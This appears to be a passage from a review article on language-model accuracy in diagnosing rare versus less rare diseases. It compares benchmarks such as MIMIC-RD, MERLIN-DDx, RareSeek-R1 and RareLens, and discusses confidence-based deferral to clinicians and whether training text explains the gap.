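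The researchers grouped the diseases by Orphanet's prevalence figures. Ultra-rare diseases affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, and less rare diseases affect at least that many. Diseases in the less rare group, such as neurofibromatosis type 1, are still rare, so the comparison doesn't include common diseases such as pneumonia.

| System | Right first answer, less rare | Right first answer, ultra-rare |
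|---|---|---|
| Seven small open models | 33–41% | 1.4–4.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, also small | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Five medical models | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, findings only | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Phenotype retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The last two systems, Exomiser and a phenotype retriever, are not language models. Clinicians use Exomiser to rank candidate genes, but the researchers ran it without the patient's genetic data. They built the phenotype retriever, which compares the patient's findings with curated profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share.

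Larger models help most with ultra-rare diseases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does only moderately better than the small models on less rare diseases but at least four times as well on ultra-rare ones. The study did not include the leading closed models, which may do better still. The table overstates the benefit of reasoning because the model returned no answer for 90 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, mostly harder cases. Reasoning added 1.9 points on the cases the model answered.

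A few well-known diseases make the accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases look larger than it is. Neurofibromatosis type 1 accounts for 35% of the patients with less rare diseases in the full collection, and five diseases account for 60%. If every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases drops from about 40% to about 10%. It is then two to six times their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases, instead of roughly nine to 25 times.

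The retriever's result suggests that the findings often contain enough information to identify an ultra-rare disease. The retriever's accuracy is very uncertain, however, because curators sometimes took a disease's profile from the same article that described the patient. With the profiles unchanged, the retriever got 49.4% of ultra-rare cases right. When Jiang and colleagues removed findings that had no source other than the patient's own article, accuracy fell to 25.6%. When they removed every finding that the article supported, it fell to 5.2%, hardly better than the best small models. Tests on outside patient collections suggest that the true accuracy is in the upper half of this range. The language models may also have an unfair advantage, since their training text probably includes many of the same articles.

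### Leaving uncertain cases to a clinician

One safeguard is to let the model answer only when it is confident and leave the other patients to a clinician. How well this can work depends on how often the model is right when it answers for every patient.

Suppose a model is right about a share $p$ of $N$ patients and answers only for a share $c$ of them. At best, all $pN$ right answers are among the $cN$ that it gives, so

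$$\text{accuracy on answered cases} \le \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right).$$

The best small model, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly diagnoses 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, or 46 in 1,000. If it answers only for the 100 of those 1,000 patients it is most confident about, at most 46 of its answers can be right. Better calibration can't raise this limit, because it changes only which of its diagnoses the model gives.

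If a model answers for 10% of patients, $p$ must be at least 5% for half of its answers to be right. All eight small models and three of the five medical models have a lower $p$. The share of answers that can be right rises when a model answers for fewer patients. For Llama, it reaches 100% when the model answers for only 4.6% of patients, but clinicians would then have to diagnose the other 954 in every 1,000 without its help.

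Real confidence scores do much worse than the limit. The patients Qwen2.5-14B was most confident about made up 16% of the ultra-rare group, and it was right for 18% of them. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence varied so little that the smallest group its scores could separate as most confident contained 92% of the patients, and it was right for only 5% of them.

Good overall accuracy can hide failures on rare diseases. If 50 of 1,000 patients have ultra-rare diseases, and a model correctly diagnoses 4.6% of them and 40% of the others, its overall accuracy is 38%. In principle, it could be right every time if it answered for only 10% of patients. But it gives the right diagnosis for only two or three of the 50, so however well it chooses when to answer, at least 47 of them get a wrong diagnosis or none. Deferral can spare these patients a misleading suggestion, but the clinician still has to find the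 disease.

Larger models pass the test more easily. The DeepSeek models get 15.8% to 22.4% of first answers right, so they could in principle answer for a tenth of ultra-rare patients without a mistake, although passing the test doesn't show that they would. Showing the clinician five suggestions also raises the limit, because $p$ is then the share of patients whose disease is in the list. Even so, four of the eight small models can't include the right disease for as many as half of the patients they answer for.

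Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the retriever's first and second scores is a much better confidence signal than the first score alone. A patient with many recorded findings gets high scores for many diseases, so a high first score is weak evidence that the first disease is right. Subtracting the second score removes the part that both share. When the gap was used to select the most confident tenth of patients with ultra-rare diseases, the retriever was right 81% of the time, compared with 46% when the first score was used. In the strictest version of the test, which lowered the retriever's overall accuracy to 5.2%, its accuracy on patients selected by the gap was only 12.3%.

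The gap tends to grow with the number of findings, which puts patients with few findings at a disadvantage. None of the 217 patients in the sample with only one or two findings qualified for a confident answer, although the retriever was right for 19.4% of them. It was right only slightly more often, 24.0% of the time, for patients with eight to eleven findings. Clinicians would therefore almost never get a confident suggestion for patients at a first appointment, who have had few examinations. Withholding an answer can also cause harm. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its answer than when they had no model, because they took the missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong.

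### Is the training text to blame?

One explanation for the gap is that language models are trained on far more text about some diseases than others. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and proposes a system, MoBayes, in which the language model doesn't make the diagnosis. It only asks the patient questions and turns the replies into findings. A separate program has a table of how often each finding occurs with each disease. After every reply, the program updates the probability of each disease using Bayes' theorem and chooses the next question, until one probability is high enough to give a diagnosis.

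They compared MoBayes with GPT-5.4 working alone on 50 simulated patients. The patients came from DDxPlus, a synthetic dataset with 49 diseases, which the researchers divided into thirds by prevalence. "Rare" here means the least common third of the list. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Disease group | Patients | MoBayes right | GPT-5.4 alone right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 18 | 11 |
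| Medium | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| Rare | 13 | 9 | 7 |

In Kesmen and colleagues' experiment, the share of patients MoBayes diagnoses correctly falls from 90% for common diseases to 69% for rare ones, while GPT-5.4's share barely changes (55% and 54%). The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that training text puts the language model at a disadvantage on rare diseases. Kesmen and colleagues describe MoBayes's results as nearly flat across the groups and say that GPT-5.4 gets much worse on rare diseases, but they base this on a score that combines accuracy on answered cases with the share of cases answered. By that score, MoBayes goes from 95 on common diseases to 83 on rare ones.

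A second experiment better supports the idea that language models contain more information about rare diseases than they use when they diagnose. GPT-5.4 produced a table of findings for 18 diseases, and the researchers generated patients from probabilities that the same model supplied separately. When GPT-5.4 diagnosed these patients in conversation, its combined score was 95 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones. MoBayes, using GPT-5.4's table, scored 83 and 84. The difference was smaller with Gemini 3.1, which scored 88 on common diseases and 79 on rare ones, while MoBayes scored 69 and 82.

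However, the setup favours MoBayes. The program that created the patients drew each finding independently given the disease, as MoBayes assumes, but real symptoms tend to occur together. Each version also had only 50 patients.

In another run of MoBayes on the DDxPlus patients, the researchers made the system ignore prevalence by replacing the diseases' actual frequencies with equal priors. The number of rare-disease patients diagnosed correctly rose from 8 to 10 out of 13, but the number in the medium group fell from 13 to 11 out of 17. The total stayed at 35 out of 50, so removing the prior moved mistakes from one group to another, as logit adjustment did in coding.

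None of these experiments measured how often each disease appears in the training text. Jiang and colleagues couldn't measure it either, so they used the number of patient records for each disease in their collection as a rough proxy for how much researchers had written about it. When they compared less rare and ultra-rare diseases with equal numbers of records, 95% of the accuracy gap remained. The gap was slightly wider when they matched diseases in pairs, but they had only 13 pairs. They conclude that they can't separate the effect of a disease's prevalence from the effect of how often it appears in the training text.

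They also discuss a contrary result from RareArena, a benchmark built from published case reports. Its creators found that accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer, but was linked to how often PubMed articles mention a disease. The two results may differ because the groups found their patients differently. Doctors often publish a case because it is unusual, so an extremely rare disease can have plenty of reports, and language models may have been trained on them.

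To test directly whether accuracy depends on how common a condition is or on how often the training text mentions it, researchers would need a model with public training text, so that they could count the mentions. They would also need conditions for which the two differ, such as ultra-rare diseases that every medical textbook describes and everyday injuries that few articles cover. Lower accuracy on the everyday injuries would suggest that the number of mentions matters, because these injuries are not rare.

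### Rare diseases in real hospital notes

The patients in *One Score, Two Decisions* have tidy lists of findings, most of which a curator chose because they fit the disease, but hospital records are messier. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help search the notes of 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients for rare diseases, and found possible mentions for 223 patients. Four medical students then checked these mentions, and at least three had to agree, which left 145 patients with 120 different diseases. Because the search used disease names rather than ICD codes, it could include diseases that have no ICD code of their own.

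The researchers extracted each patient's findings from the discharge summary and asked five open models for the ten most likely rare diseases.

| Model | Right disease first | Right disease in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 9.5% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral 70B | 6.8% | 22.6% |

Patients had about 128 findings each, far more than in earlier collections. Many of these findings were probably unrelated to the rare disease, since a patient with an inherited disorder may be in hospital for a fall or an infection. The models did better when the patient's findings matched the textbook description of the disease. OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3, did worse than the general-purpose Llama 3.3.

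The test reveals little about bias toward common diseases because the prompt asks only for rare ones, which prevents a model that would normally answer "pneumonia" from making that mistake. Eiz AlDin and colleagues also don't compare rare diseases with common ones or group them by prevalence, so their results show how hard the task is but not how much of the difficulty comes from rarity.

Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026), in *MERLIN-DDx*, come closer to testing the bias because their task includes both common and uncommon conditions. They cut MIMIC-IV discharge summaries down to what staff would have known when the patient arrived, then have a model predict the patient's discharge codes, shortened to three characters.

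The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 7,299 admissions in two ways. One version learned only from the notes and codes. The other also learned from step-by-step reasoning written by three language models. A program had compared the answer at each step with WikiDoc, an online medical encyclopedia, or with the patient's recorded codes. The table shows average F1 for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Head codes have at least 100 training cases, body codes have 10 to 99, and tail codes have fewer than 10.

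| Qwen3-32B | Head (153 codes) | Body (349 codes) | Tail (328 codes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.3% | 13.2% | 5.7% |
| Trained on codes only | 37.0% | 17.9% | 7.3% |
| Trained on codes and reasoning | 40.1% | 23.3% | 9.6% |

Before the model had trained on any of these admissions, its F1 on head codes was already 4.6 times its F1 on tail codes. Local case counts can't explain this difference, so at least part of the gap must have another source. It may come from unequal exposure in earlier training, or from the lower prevalence of tail codes, which by itself reduces precision and therefore F1.

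Training on codes alone helped common (head) codes more than rare (tail) codes and raised the ratio between them to 5.1. Adding the reasoning lowered the ratio to 4.2. The reasoning helped codes of intermediate frequency (body codes) most, by 5.4 points over training on codes alone, compared with 3.1 points for head codes and 2.3 for tail codes. The best model's F1 on tail codes was still below 10%.

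Training on many more real cases had a larger effect on macro-F1 than the reasoning did. GatorTronS, a classifier with only 345 million parameters, was trained on 50 to 80 times as many admissions and reached a macro-F1 of 25.5%, compared with 20.9% for the best Qwen model on the same test patients. But it also assigned 33.6 codes per admission, about three times as many as the Qwen model, and its micro-F1 was much lower (29.3% against 50.7%). Some of its advantage on uncommon codes may therefore come with many false positives.

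The tail codes in this study are less rare than those in full ICD coding. Nine cases among 7,299 admissions is the same rate as about 150 among the 122,000 ICD-10 summaries in MIMIC-IV. Three-character codes also combine related diseases. E72, for instance, covers urea cycle disorders and other disorders of amino-acid metabolism. The researchers also excluded 60.7% of the admissions they considered because WikiDoc had no usable entry for the main diagnosis under the patient's complaint. Results for specific rare diseases could well be worse than the results for tail codes.

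### Specialized systems and selected patients

Reported accuracy is far higher for systems built for rare diseases. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model, RareSeek-R1, on texts that included 48,852 records of patients with confirmed diagnoses. Its first answer was right for 68.4% of 4,306 other patients from the same hospitals. For 283 patients from other hospitals, it was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.

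Much of this accuracy depends on having the full record. When Yang and colleagues gave RareSeek-R1 only the standardized findings that a program had extracted from the first group's records, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 19.2%, which is close to the best result in MIMIC-RD. Tests that use lists of findings may therefore underestimate what a model could do with a patient's notes. Tests that use full records can overestimate it, because the records may include information that doctors obtained only after they suspected the disease, such as genetic results, scans and responses to treatment.

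High accuracy on patients with rare diseases doesn't show that a model is free of bias toward common diseases. Every patient in the RareSeek-R1 tests has a rare disease, so the tests don't penalize a model that predicts rare diseases for everyone. The hospitals had also already diagnosed these patients, so the tests leave out people whose rare disease nobody recognized. Stories about individual patients whom AI helped to diagnose are even weaker evidence, because they don't count the patients whom the same system missed or sent for needless tests.

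A better test would also include patients with common diseases. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 42,836 cases of rare diseases and 114,689 others from published case reports and MIMIC-IV. Their system combines the answers of several language models. One part uses what a doctor would know at a first visit to estimate whether the patient has any rare disease. Its AUC was 0.917, only slightly above GPT-5's 0.905, so general models can apparently recognize that a case looks unusual when asked directly. Naming the disease from the same information is harder. RareLens ranked the right one first for 65.5% of patients, and GPT-5 did so for 57.1%. With laboratory and imaging results, these figures rose to 88.4% and 81.0%.

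The test of whether the model could name the disease used 8,567 cases, exactly a fifth of the rare-disease cases, so it probably included no patients with common diseases. The screening test included both, but had far more rare-disease cases than a clinic would see. If the rare-disease cases came mostly from published reports and the others mostly from hospital records, the model could also have learned to tell them apart by writing style.

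About 82% of the screening model's alerts were correct at the chosen threshold, in a test set where 27% of patients had a rare disease. In a clinic where 5% of patients had one, only about 39% of alerts would be correct at the same error rates.
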